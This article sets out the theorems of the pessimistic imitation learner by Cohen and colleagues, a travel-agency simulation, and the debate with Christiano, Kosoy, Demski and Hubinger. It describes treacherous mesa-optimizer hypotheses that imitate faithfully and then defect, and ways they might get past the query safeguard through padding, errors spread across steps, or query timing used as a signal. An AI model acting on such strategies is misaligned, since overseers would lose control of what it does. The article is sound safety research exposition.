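The proof uses a score, the sum over the best n hypotheses of prior weight times the probability of the data so far. This score is at least w times the true probability of the data and at most the Bayesian mixture's probability. Unlike probabilities, the scores for all the possible next actions can add up to more than the current score, because a different set of n hypotheses may be best after each action. The two bounds keep the total relative excess to at most 1/w in expectation, which in turn limits the errors of the average.

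The next stage recovers individual hypotheses from the averages. The average over the top n and the average over the top n − 1 differ only because of the hypothesis ranked n, so the two averages determine its prediction. If that hypothesis has only a small share of the top n's weight, a small error in the averages can mean a large error in its prediction. Every member of the top set has a share of at least α, so its squared errors are larger than those of the averages by at most a factor of order 1/α². The top set also has at most 1/α members, since the hypothesis ranked n cannot have more than 1/n of the top n's weight. Multiplying these two bounds gives α⁻³, and keeping track of the constants turns 6/w + 3 into 24/w + 12.

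The last stage of the proof accounts for the steps that the imitator does not learn from. The query probability θ is the total gap between the demonstrator's true probabilities and the minima, so θ² is at most |A| times the sum of the squared errors. But the imitator sees what the demonstrator would have done only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, so each step adds on the order of θ × θ² to the observed errors. The theorem therefore bounds a sum of cubes, while an observer who saw every action would get the stronger bound on squares.

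### The travel agency

In the simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator has 17 possible actions, which are the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no answers and a blank for steps with no client request. The model class is the one described earlier, with 531,441 equally weighted hypotheses, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. At the first request, the top set contains every hypothesis. Any answer that includes a no has probability zero under some hypothesis, so the only answer the imitator can give without querying is four yeses. It gives that answer with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 and otherwise queries.

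The paper gives the posterior of one run at step 1,000, and its weights imply that the demonstrator had by then answered 44 requests for the client who always wants a Michelin star. For this client, she says yes to vegetarian dishes with probability 2/3, to a star with probability 1, to local specialties with probability 1/3, and to the Instagram question with probability 1. The answer "no, yes, no, yes" therefore has probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/9.

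One rival hypothesis puts local specialties at 2/3 instead of 1/3 and gives the answer "no, yes, no, yes" probability 1/9. It has only about one four-millionth of the true hypothesis's weight, but that is still far above the 10⁻¹⁴ cutoff for the top set. Another rival makes the same error and also wrongly puts the star at 2/3. It would lower the minimum to 2/27, but its relative weight, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, has just fallen below the cutoff. So the imitator gives "no, yes, no, yes" a probability of 1/9, half of what the demonstrator gives it. The imitator's probabilities for all the answers, calculated the same way, add up to 10/27, so it would query at this client's next request with probability 17/27, or about 63 percent.

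Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, each with a different random seed, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries, about 1.5 percent of the steps. No client quit in any run.

A rough calculation accounts for the number of queries. When the truth for a question is 1/3, three answers contain two noes and one yes on average, so the relative weight of a hypothesis that puts it at 2/3 halves with every three answers. Falling below 10⁻¹⁴ takes 46.5 halvings, or about 140 answers. Three clients therefore take about 420 answers, and somewhat more because querying about each client continues until its slowest question is resolved. Once the last rival hypothesis for a client leaves the top set, queries about that client nearly stop.

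Theorem 1 gives a far larger number for the same settings. With |A| = 17, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and 1/w = 531,441, it limits the expected sum of θ³ to

17 × 10⁴² × 12,754,596 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

In the simulation this sum averaged at most about 487, since θ³ is never more than θ and the θs add up to the expected number of queries. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of 32,768 steps, even if the imitator queries at every step, so the theorem places no restriction on a run of this length. Even raising α to w, where the guarantee of Theorem 2 disappears, leaves the limit at about 3 × 10²⁵.

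Theorem 2 is much more informative here. The chance that the truth ever leaves the top set is at most 531,441 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 5 in a billion. While the truth is in the top set, the minimum probability of any answer without a star is zero for the star-loving client, and the demonstrator never omits the star when queried. The chance that this client ever gets a restaurant without a star therefore has the same bound, however long the run. The Bayesian imitator that kept updating on its own answers after ten yeses had a 1.7 percent chance of the same mistake. The simulation alone could not have established so low a bound, since 20 runs without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 14 percent per run.

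Part of the gap between 487 and 10⁵⁰ arises because the bound covers every possible model class. The errors of a full Bayesian mixture typically grow with ln(1/w), which is 13.2 for the agency. A learner that uses only its single best hypothesis can make on the order of 1/w errors, because each of many hypotheses may fail at a different step and have to be ruled out separately. Theorem 1 resembles the second case, with an additional factor of α⁻³. Cohen and colleagues call their route to that factor circuitous and do not know whether it can be improved. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 online post that announced the result, however, expresses the view that much tighter bounds are possible.

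Cohen and colleagues also propose a way to start from a better w. The demonstrator acts alone for the first N steps, and the posterior at that point serves as the prior in the theorems. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single step nearly doubles the weight of the truth. If each false hypothesis differs from the truth at only one step, and that step is different for each, every step removes just one hypothesis and hardly changes the weight of the truth. The agency is closer to the first case. But even if this phase raised the weight of the truth to 0.99, a top set with α = 0.01 would leave the bound of Theorem 1 at about 6 × 10⁸, nearly 19,000 times the length of the run.

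## What the 2022 theorems say about unlikely events

Theorem 1 limits how often the pessimistic imitator queries, and Theorem 2 shows that the top set is likely to always contain the true hypothesis. Neither bounds how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator acts. Cohen and colleagues derive that bound by comparing the imitator with the demonstrator at a single step and then multiplying over the run.

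### The factor of 1 + θ

While the truth is in the top set, the imitator's total probability for an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. In symbols, let d be the demonstrator's probability of some action and i the probability that the imitator chooses it without asking. Then i is at most d, a query adds θd, and the total is

i + θd ≤ (1 + θ)·d.

The inequality follows directly from the definition of the imitator, and Theorems 4 and 5 both rest on it. It gives only an upper bound. For example, for the star-loving client at step 1,000 of the simulation, θ is 17/27 and the bound is 1.63. The demonstrator always asks for a star and an Instagram look for this client, so her answers vary only in the other two features. The table shows the probabilities calculated from the posterior that Cohen and colleagues give for that step.

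| Other features requested | Demonstrator | Imitator without asking | Imitator including queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dishes only | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.391 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.214 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.251 | 1.13 |
| Local specialties only | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.144 | 1.30 |

An action reaches the ceiling only if the imitator's own probability for it already equals the demonstrator's.

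The imitator's own probabilities, in the third column, fall short of the demonstrator's by exactly θ in total. This holds whenever the truth is in the top set, and it makes Theorem 3 a short step from Theorem 1. Let R be the event that the truth stays in the top set at every step, and let s stand for the right-hand side of Theorem 1, |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12). If α is below w, Theorem 3 gives

E[ Σ (Σₐ |i − d|)³ given R ] ≤ s / (1 − α/w).

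The inner sum runs over actions and the outer sum over all steps. Averaging only over runs in R can raise the average by at most a factor of one over the probability of R, which explains the denominator. Since the total is finite, the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. But convergence alone guarantees little about events, because early errors can have lasting effects. A client who quits in the first month, for example, does not come back when the imitator improves in the second. Cohen and colleagues note that events unfold similarly under the imitator and the demonstrator only if the errors are small over the imitator's whole lifetime.

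### Fairness

To go from one step to a whole run, Cohen and colleagues assume that the environment and the demonstrator are *fair*. This means that both may respond to the actions and observations so far, but not to the record of who chose each action.

Either half of the assumption can fail. A client might quit on learning that a program answers most requests, even if every answer is right. An employee whom the imitator consults only twice a month might become less familiar with the clients and start to answer differently. Cohen and colleagues accept the restriction because no imitator could make events unfold as before if the environment responded differently to the same action depending on who took it.

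In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, who had earlier designed a learner that defers to an advisor, pointed out that a person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. She added that the method does not deal with hypotheses that do harm through the physical side effects of computing them, rather than through their predictions. Cohen agreed that this was worth noting. The theorems are only about actions and observations, so they cannot cover harm of that kind.

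### From one step to a whole run

With fairness, the ratio of the imitator's probability for a run to the demonstrator's depends only on the actions. If the imitator never queries during the run, every factor in the ratio is i/d, which is at most 1. Summing over all such runs in a bad event B gives

M(B and R, with no queries) ≤ D(B).

This holds for runs of any length. All the extra probability of a bad event must therefore come from runs in which the imitator asks the demonstrator at least once. Asking can add probability even though she then chooses the action, because the chance that the imitator asks and she picks a given action adds to the chance that the imitator takes that action without asking.

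If the imitator may query, each step contributes a factor of at most 1 + θ, and 1 + θ is never more than e^θ. So if the query probabilities along a run add up to at most C, the run's factor is at most e^C:

M(B and R, with Σθ ≤ C) ≤ e^C·D(B).

No single C covers every run, as a small example shows, so this is not a bounded-factor guarantee. Suppose the model class for a yes-or-no question contains only "2/3" and "1", with equal prior weights, and "2/3" is true. Let α be 10⁻¹⁴. Until the demonstrator answers no to a query, the imitator queries with probability 1/3 and a yes comes up with probability 8/9 instead of 2/3, as before.

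The demonstrator outputs yes a hundred times in a row with probability 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The imitator does so with probability about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3 × 10¹² times as high. At each step there is a 1 in 9 chance that the imitator queries and gets a no, which eliminates "1" and ends the querying for good. This takes nine steps on average, and a hundred yeses in a row occur only in the rare runs where it has not happened.

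The ratio grows without limit as the streak gets longer. A streak of n yeses can contain exactly one query, at any of the n steps. Each of these n cases has probability (1/3)·(2/3)ⁿ, a third of the demonstrator's probability for the whole streak, so the imitator's probability for the streak is at least n/3 times the demonstrator's. The truth still has 40 percent of the posterior weight after the one queried yes, so it will almost certainly stay in the top set. No constant c therefore satisfies M(B) ≤ c·D(B) for every event B in an endless run, even if we exclude the runs in which the truth leaves the top set.

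For a run of fixed length t, M(B) is at most 2ᵗ·D(B) while the truth stays in the top set, because θ is at most 1 and each factor is therefore at most 2. This crude bound is a useful comparison for the theorems that follow.

### Why the sum of query probabilities can keep growing

The exponent C is a sum of query probabilities, but Theorem 1 limits the sum of their cubes. Hölder's inequality links the two. In the form needed here, the cube of an average is at most the average of the cubes. Applied to the query probabilities of t steps and rearranged, this gives

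Σθ ≤ t^(2/3)·(Σθ³)^(1/3).

The two sides are equal if θ is the same at every step. Suppose the cubes add up to 1. They can do so over 1,000 steps with θ = 0.1, in which case the query probabilities add up to 100. They can also do so over a million steps with θ = 0.01, in which case the query probabilities add up to 10,000. A fixed total of cubes thus allows the plain sum to grow as t^(2/3). (A remark in the paper puts the growth at t², but its own derivation gives t^(2/3).)

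Theorem 4 turns this into a bound on KL divergence. At one step, the log ratio between imitator and demonstrator is at most ln(1 + θ) for every action, so its average is also at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ. Adding up the steps and applying Hölder's inequality gives, for a fair environment and demonstrator and α below w,

KL(M‖D) ≤ s^(1/3)·t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w),

where both distributions cover the first t steps and only runs in R. The bound per step goes to zero as t grows, but the total keeps rising. In the online discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much data it would take to bring the divergence over whole histories down to some small ε. Cohen replied that his bound would not approach zero with any amount of data.

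For the travel agency, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁹ nats. The divergence cannot exceed 22,713 nats, because ln(1 + θ) is at most ln 2 at each of the 32,768 steps. The simulation suggests a much smaller figure: using the roughly 487 queries of the simulated runs in place of Theorem 1, the same argument gives about 487 nats.

Even that is probably far too high. In the table above, the imitator's distribution over answers diverges from the demonstrator's by 0.0098 nats, while the proof's bound for the same step is 0.63. If the bound were equally loose at every step with a chance of a query, the actual divergence over the run would be about 7.5 nats. That would still give little protection against rare events. By the single-event inequality derived earlier, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator could have a probability of about 40 percent under the imitator.

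### Theorem 5

Theorem 5, the paper's main result, deals with a single event directly. This is difficult because Theorem 1 limits an average over all runs, while a bad event may consist of unusual runs with a lot of querying, as the hundred yeses did. If B and R together have probability p under the imitator, the average of Σθ³ within them can be as high as s/p.

The shape of the result follows from splitting the runs at some threshold C. Runs in which the query probabilities add up to at most C contribute no more than e^C·D(B). In the remaining runs, Hölder's inequality forces the sum of cubes above C³/t². Since that sum averages at most s, it can exceed C³/t² with probability at most t²s/C³. Therefore

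M(B and R) ≤ e^C·D(B) + t²s/C³

for any C we like. The rarer the event is under the demonstrator, the larger C can be before the first term matters. But C cannot go much above ln(1/D(B)), which leaves roughly t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/D(B)).

Cohen and colleagues avoid the split by averaging over the runs in the event, which gives a sharper inequality for p = M(B and R):

p·exp( −(t²s/p)^(1/3) ) ≤ D(B).

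Solving for p gives Theorem 5. For a fair environment and demonstrator, any fixed t, and any event B in the first t steps,

M(B and R) ≤ t²s / [ ln( t²s / (27·D(B)) ) − 3·ln ln( 1 + t^(2/3)·s^(1/3) / (3·D(B)^(1/3)) ) ]³.

The limit in Theorem 5 depends on D(B) only through logarithms, so it falls *polylogarithmically*, in proportion to a power of a logarithm, and not in proportion to D(B) itself. Once the event is rare enough for the theorem to apply, squaring its probability, say from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, divides the limit by only about eight. The theorem is therefore not a bounded-factor guarantee, which would put a constant limit on the ratio between the two probabilities of an unsafe action. Cohen wrote in the online discussion that he cared most about that ratio.

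### The bound in numbers

The limit is informative only when it is below 1, which happens when D(B) is below exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). Even in a very easy problem, with two equally weighted hypotheses, two actions, α = 0.01 and a run of 100 steps, D(B) has to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶¹⁵. The crude factor of 2¹⁰⁰ gives a limit below 1 once D(B) is below about 10⁻³⁰.

For the travel agency, with s at about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ and t at 32,768, t²s is about 2.3 × 10⁵⁹, and its cube root is about 6 × 10¹⁹. Theorem 5 therefore says nothing about an event unless the demonstrator's probability for it is below roughly

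e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

No event that can happen in the agency is unlikely enough for the theorem to restrict it. At each step, any request or blank has probability at least 1/16, and any answer the demonstrator might give has probability at least 1/81, so any complete history she could produce has probability at least 1296⁻³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁰²⁰⁰⁰. The theorem can restrict events that are impossible under the demonstrator, but we do not need it for those. If D(B) is zero, every history in B contains an action she would never take, and the factor of 1 + θ already makes that action's probability zero while the truth is in the top set.

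For events that are merely rare, the crude factor gives a tighter limit. The factor is 2³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, so its limit drops below 1 when D(B) is below about 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁴. That threshold is also too small to be of much practical use, but it is far larger than e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). With the agency's settings, Theorem 5 can improve on the crude factor only in runs longer than about 3s, or 6.5 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Its contribution is to show that the limit on an event's probability goes to zero as D(B) does, at a rate that depends on t² rather than on 2ᵗ.

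### When the truth drops out

All of these bounds apply to runs in R. To limit M(B) itself, we have to add the probability that the truth ever leaves the top set, which Theorem 2 puts at no more than α/w:

M(B) ≤ (the limit in Theorem 5) + α/w.

The extra term does not shrink with D(B), so the full guarantee is partly additive. In the agency, this term is about 5 in a billion, which exceeds the probability of a one-in-a-billion event. A smaller α would reduce the term but raise the exponent of 6 × 10¹⁹ by the same factor, because s^(1/3) is proportional to 1/α.

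Koen Holtman, another participant in the online discussion, described what can happen when α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, all of which have predicted the demonstrator perfectly so far, and all but the true one predict the same lethal action at the next step. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set contains only 10,000 of them. The true one is almost certainly not among them, so the imitator takes the lethal action without querying. Here α/w is a million, so Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set contains all the hypotheses and the imitator queries.

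### Weaknesses and later work

Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on 1/α, which the later theorems inherit from Theorem 1, unfortunate. They also consider the quartic dependence on 1/w a weakness of their approach in the worst case. They write that they may have failed to find stronger results that need no further assumptions. They explain the polylogarithmic form of Theorem 5 by noting that a limit on the expected amount of querying does not rule out prolonged querying within an unlikely event.

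The examples above suggest that both explanations are partly right. The hundred yeses show that the ratio can become very large, so no better proof would give the pessimistic imitator a constant factor over an endless run. But the bound is weaker than 2ᵗ until the run has lasted 10⁵⁰ steps, so most of its size must come from the method of proof. A tighter version would probably have to track how far the imitator's distribution moves at each step, because θ can be many times larger than that distance, as in the table.

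No one appears to have published a tighter version of Theorem 5, though later work has bounded other quantities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses pessimism to check individual actions before an AI takes them. It illustrates this with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous can be wrong, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper limit, because the correct member's prediction cannot be higher.

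When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues pick the hypothesis with the greatest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior weight. The chosen hypothesis must then predict at least as much harm as the true one, so its prediction is an upper limit on the true probability of harm. They do not work out how much data this takes. When observations can depend on one another, as they do in the agency, the limit is the highest probability of harm predicted by any hypothesis in a plausible set, which contains the true hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ.

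This bound does not compare the AI with a demonstrator, so no difference between the two compounds over the run as it does in Theorem 5. But the hypotheses must predict harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing data about harm to future work. By contrast, Theorem 5 covers every event at once, including harms that nobody has thought to describe. Both approaches need the true hypothesis to have some prior weight.

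Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the Bayesian approach. Their learner faces a sequence of situations with no resets and can ask a mentor for help. The mentor always takes the same action in the same situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the learner never observes. The learner aims to make the product of these probabilities, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, as high as the mentor's.

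Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization* instead of a prior. This means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. They show that this assumption alone is not enough, because in the worst case any learner that queries the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning could handle, their algorithm's query rate and its shortfall from the mentor's chance of survival both go to zero as the run gets longer.

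The shortfall is for the whole run rather than the average step, so the result is much stronger than the usual guarantees for online learning. But the guarantee is additive, and for a run of any given length the shortfall may be far larger than the mentor's own chance of causing a catastrophe.

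## The dispute over query costs and the prior, 2021 to 2025

The number of queries the pessimistic imitator needs depends on w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and on which wrong hypotheses hold the rest of the weight. Researchers began arguing about this as soon as Cohen announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* in February 2021.

### What Cohen claimed to have solved

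Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, coined the term *inner alignment* and set out the problem with colleagues in 2019. Training searches a large space of models for one that scores well. A high-scoring model may be a planner with its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a planner a *mesa-optimizer*. As long as good scores serve its goal, it behaves in training just like a model that simply does the task.

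Bayesian imitation has its own version of the problem. The imitator gives weight to any hypothesis that predicts the demonstrator well, and a rich model class contains hypotheses that predict by simulating intelligent agents. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of a treacherous hypothesis that simulates an alien civilization. The aliens realize that they are in a simulation, predict the demonstrator correctly until their hypothesis has gained weight, and then deliberately supply a harmful prediction.

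The theorems hold regardless of motive. As long as the truth is in the top set, the harmful prediction almost always leads to a query instead of the harmful action, and the demonstrator's answer then removes most or all of the treacherous hypothesis's weight. That hypothesis can determine what the imitator does only if the truth has dropped out of the top set, which is unlikely by Theorem 2.

Cohen pointed out that one query interrupts a single treacherous hypothesis, even if it has n times the weight of the truth. The number of queries needed for safety depends on the number of steps at which some plausible hypothesis is wrong, rather than on how much weight a treacherous hypothesis has.

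### Christiano's N hypotheses

Paul Christiano constructed a case with as many such steps as possible. There are N hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one of these decisions, all N − 1 wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. Nobody knows in advance which decision it is. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which all predict the demonstrator's action correctly.

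The imitator therefore always sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others. The lone hypothesis is wrong every time except once, when it is the only one that is right. An imitator that always sided with the majority would cause the catastrophe, so it has to query whenever the hypotheses disagree. Cohen replied that the decisions are not quite alike, because each answer refutes some hypotheses, but he accepted the conclusion. If the special decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator makes about N/2 queries before only the true hypothesis remains, or about 500 when N is 1,000. With equal prior weights, w is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w.

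Christiano thought the prior weight w for a real person is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which has about 30 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Needing 1/w queries would then be hopeless. Cohen added that his own bound was worse than 1/w.

Cohen's main reply was that Christiano's case is nothing like the start of learning. Cohen thought that if the imitator first observed a paragraph the demonstrator wrote, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as answers keep eliminating hypotheses at this rate, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

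If this phase ends, the hypotheses that still outweigh the truth can all predict the demonstrator and go wrong only on purpose, at different steps. The truth's weight then no longer depends on the original w, and is roughly the ratio of its prior weight to that of the treacherous hypotheses. If the treacherous hypotheses started with 1,000 times the weight of the truth, for example, the truth now has about a thousandth of the total, and on the order of 1,000 queries remain.

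Christiano agreed that the cost would be logarithmic for a while, but noted that the theorem does not show this. He wanted a proof of the step the argument depends on. Cohen agreed, but warned that it might be hard to do more than "write out in math what I said in English, and name it Assumption 2."

### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy then sketched an algorithm whose query count has the form that Cohen described. It assumes that there are two actions, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis is deterministic. The designers need a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound ε on the total prior weight of the *malign* hypotheses, the ones that could cause a catastrophe. The algorithm starts by discarding every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ.

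At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The imitator outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It outputs 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator.

Taking the winning action is safe if its margin exceeds ε, because removing every malign hypothesis would change the margin by at most ε, so the action would still win. Kosoy assumes that an imitator with no malign hypotheses would be safe.

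The query count has two parts. The imitator queries only when p₀ and p₁ are within ε of each other (with neither of them zero). While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the two are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of it. After on the order of log(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight is down to the order of ε. From then on, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most on the order of ε/δ queries remain. The total is

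O( log(1/ε) + ε/δ ).

If δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻⁶, the malign hypotheses may weigh up to 1,000 times as much as the truth. Twenty queries reduce the surviving weight to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves fewer than 2,000 hypotheses, so the imitator needs fewer than 2,000 queries in all. In a class of a billion equally weighted hypotheses built like Christiano's case, an imitator that queries at every disagreement would need about 500 million queries.

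The method saves queries by following the side with more weight instead of requiring agreement. Harmless but mistaken hypotheses can then outweigh the true one, so the imitator may do things the demonstrator would not. Kosoy had noted earlier in the discussion that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She also acknowledged that ε and δ would be hard to determine, although she expected any safety method to need parameters of this kind.

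The logarithmic term can also be large. If δ matches Christiano's estimate and malign hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of the truth, halving the weight until it reaches ε takes about 10¹⁴ queries with two possible actions. Richer actions, such as whole paragraphs, could eliminate far more than half at a time.

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles how many queries are needed for deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, he expected on the order of (ε/δ)² queries, which is a million in the example, because a malign hypothesis can then shift probabilities slightly instead of predicting a plainly wrong action. Cohen was less sure that the extension to such people would be easy. Theorem 1 faces the difficulty that probabilities can shrink to zero and still add up to infinity, which cannot happen if each is either 0 or 1.

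### Which hypotheses are simpler

The number of queries now depends on the ratio ε/δ, the weight of malign hypotheses relative to the true one. In a prior that favors short programs, this ratio depends on how long the malign programs are compared with the true one.

Cohen thought that treacherous hypotheses are longer than correct ones. A treacherous hypothesis has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when and how to depart from it. Removing the second part leaves a shorter program that is correct. On this view the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is probably benign, and Cohen said that he worked on inner alignment only in case this view was wrong.

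Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the program, because a short program can compute a longer one and then run it. If "the truth" is a direct simulation of a person, and some clever process can work out that simulation from a shorter description, then a hypothesis that contains the clever process can be shorter than the truth. Cohen could reply that the honest hypothesis can be compressed in the same way. Christiano thought this was the central issue, and that if the reply always worked, nobody would need the pessimistic imitator, since the simplest hypothesis would already be safe.

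A small difference in length between hypotheses can greatly increase the number of queries. Suppose the hypotheses are a trillion bits long. Christiano said that he would not be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. A treacherous program that is 100 bits shorter has about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are no longer than the intended one, because anyone can pad it with arbitrary bits. This answers Cohen's point that one query is enough for one hypothesis, however much prior weight it has. Padding replaces that hypothesis with many lighter ones that could go wrong at different steps. If each needed a query, the imitator would have to make about 10³⁰ of them, which would take 40 billion trillion years at one per second.

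Cohen questioned whether so many errors would fall on different steps. Because some steps matter more than others, he expected many treacherous hypotheses to go wrong at the same ones, where a single query would deal with all of them. Christiano doubted this, because a query is nearly certain at any step where many hypotheses go wrong. He expected competent treacherous hypotheses to spread out their errors, which would keep the number of queries close to the number of hypotheses. Neither proved how many queries would be needed.

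Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, took a view closer to Christiano's. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) argued that a hypothesis about a world full of people already has to describe goals and planning, so including a planner may add little to its length. A short piece of inserted code might also turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one, in which case benign and malign hypotheses would never differ much in length. He added that nobody knows how to prove that malign hypotheses must be longer, and that if anyone did, there would be no inner alignment problem.

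Christiano put a significant probability on a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, while Cohen's best guess was that the intended hypothesis is the shorter one. The theorems do not resolve this disagreement, because their bounds take the prior weight of the true hypothesis as given.

### Hubinger's objection

Hubinger first responded that Cohen had assumed away the whole inner alignment problem, which he saw as developers' lack of control over which model training produces. He took the post to assume that the trained model is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, whereas in practice developers train a neural network and hope that it does the right thing.

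Shah corrected this reading. In the paper, Bayesian updating corresponds to the training process, and the hypotheses correspond to the models that training might select. Some of these models could be malign planners, and the algorithm keeps them from deciding what the imitator does, with a known probability of failure. Shah still agreed that this mostly leaves aside what makes inner alignment hard in practice. Hubinger then marked his comment as no longer endorsed, and after reading the paper more closely, he said he was much more excited about the research.

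Hubinger remained concerned about neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual way to train them, adjusts a single model in small steps. He likened this to keeping only the hypothesis with the most posterior weight, which leaves no other hypothesis to compare it with. Kosoy suggested training from several random starting points to approximate the top few hypotheses. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that evidence suggests larger ones vary even less.

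Vladimir Mikulik, who had worked with Hubinger on the 2019 paper, was similarly concerned that if every network in the group made the same mistake, they would agree and the imitator wouldn't query. Cohen agreed, and said in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that he claimed to solve the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning. The theorems therefore still hold, but their guarantee doesn't extend to a group of trained networks.

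### Realizability without a true hypothesis

Cohen had written that the usual difficulty with realizability does not arise for imitation, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski disagreed, arguing that the hypothesis class would have to include an exact copy of the person's brain. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with 10 meaningful settings each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Cohen answered that he meant the assumption was realistic in theory, and that he did not think anyone could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.

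Demski's deeper worry was the case where no hypothesis is exactly right. In his example, several hypotheses imitate a woman named Sally well, but a benign one is better at predicting her opinions about flowers and a malign one is better at predicting her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the benign hypothesis loses weight and may drop out of the top set, leaving only malign ones.

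The earlier example of a demonstrator who says yes half the time shows how this can happen. Suppose the class contains only "1/3" and "2/3", and α is 10⁻¹⁴. The odds between the two double or halve at random with each answer. The imitator queries at one step in three until one hypothesis is 47 answers ahead, which takes about 2,200 answers on average. The other hypothesis then drops out, and the imitator never queries again. From then on it says yes either one time in three or two times in three, instead of half the time. If one hypothesis were benign and the other malign, the benign one would drop out in half of all runs.

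Cohen replied that for every malign hypothesis that contains knowledge of butter, there should be a benign one that does too, so the ratio of their weights is still what matters. Cohen also argued that an intelligent learner would produce new hypotheses that combine the knowledge in the old ones. The third argument was that in a finite run, the benign hypothesis that is best at the end cannot have had a vanishingly small weight earlier, so a small enough α would have kept it.

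The yes-or-no example supports the last answer for short runs. After 1,000 answers the typical lead is about 32, too small for α = 10⁻¹⁴ to exclude anything. After a million answers it is about 1,000, so α would have to be on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to avoid excluding hypotheses. As Demski pointed out, if no hypothesis is true, nothing limits how far one can fall behind in an endless run. Cohen's Theorem 2 rules this out for a true hypothesis, but it does not apply to one that is only close to the truth.

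### Queries at the wrong moment

The theorems also assume that the demonstrator answers every query and that the world pauses until she does. Demski thought query timing was the problem most likely to defeat the whole approach. A malign hypothesis in the top set can't choose the imitator's action, but it can trigger a query by disagreeing with the other hypotheses. In his example, a self-driving car hands control to a person just as it needs to swerve. He also thought that a clever enough simulated agent could signal to the outside world through the timing of queries.

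Cohen replied that the imitator learns what the person does when she takes over. If she would crash after a sudden handover, an accurate hypothesis predicts the crash, and the imitator crashes whether or not it queries. The remedy is to change what it imitates. The system could warn a person in a driving simulator some steps before a possible query, and she would start steering as if she were in control. The car would use her action only if the query came. There would be false alarms, but a small team could serve many cars.

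The timing of a query could serve as a signal. A hypothesis that goes wrong once and then loses its weight can cause one query, and the choice of one step out of a million for that query carries at most about 20 bits. Cohen did not believe that 20 bits could cause a catastrophe. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel.

A demonstrator who never answers creates a different problem. Koen Holtman extended his earlier example, in which α is too large and the imitator kills its operator. Later queries get no response, and the imitator records each silence as a choice to do nothing. This evidence eventually rules out every hypothesis except those that predict inaction, so the imitator stops acting. That outcome is consistent with the convergence result, because the dead operator also does nothing.

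Christiano raised the same issue on a larger scale. If many systems use this method, they might all stop to ask for help at the same time. Kosoy replied by proposing to start with a single AI project that works out how to organize the rest, instead of relying on trillions of robots that wait for human approval.

### Whether advanced imitators are safe without the theorems

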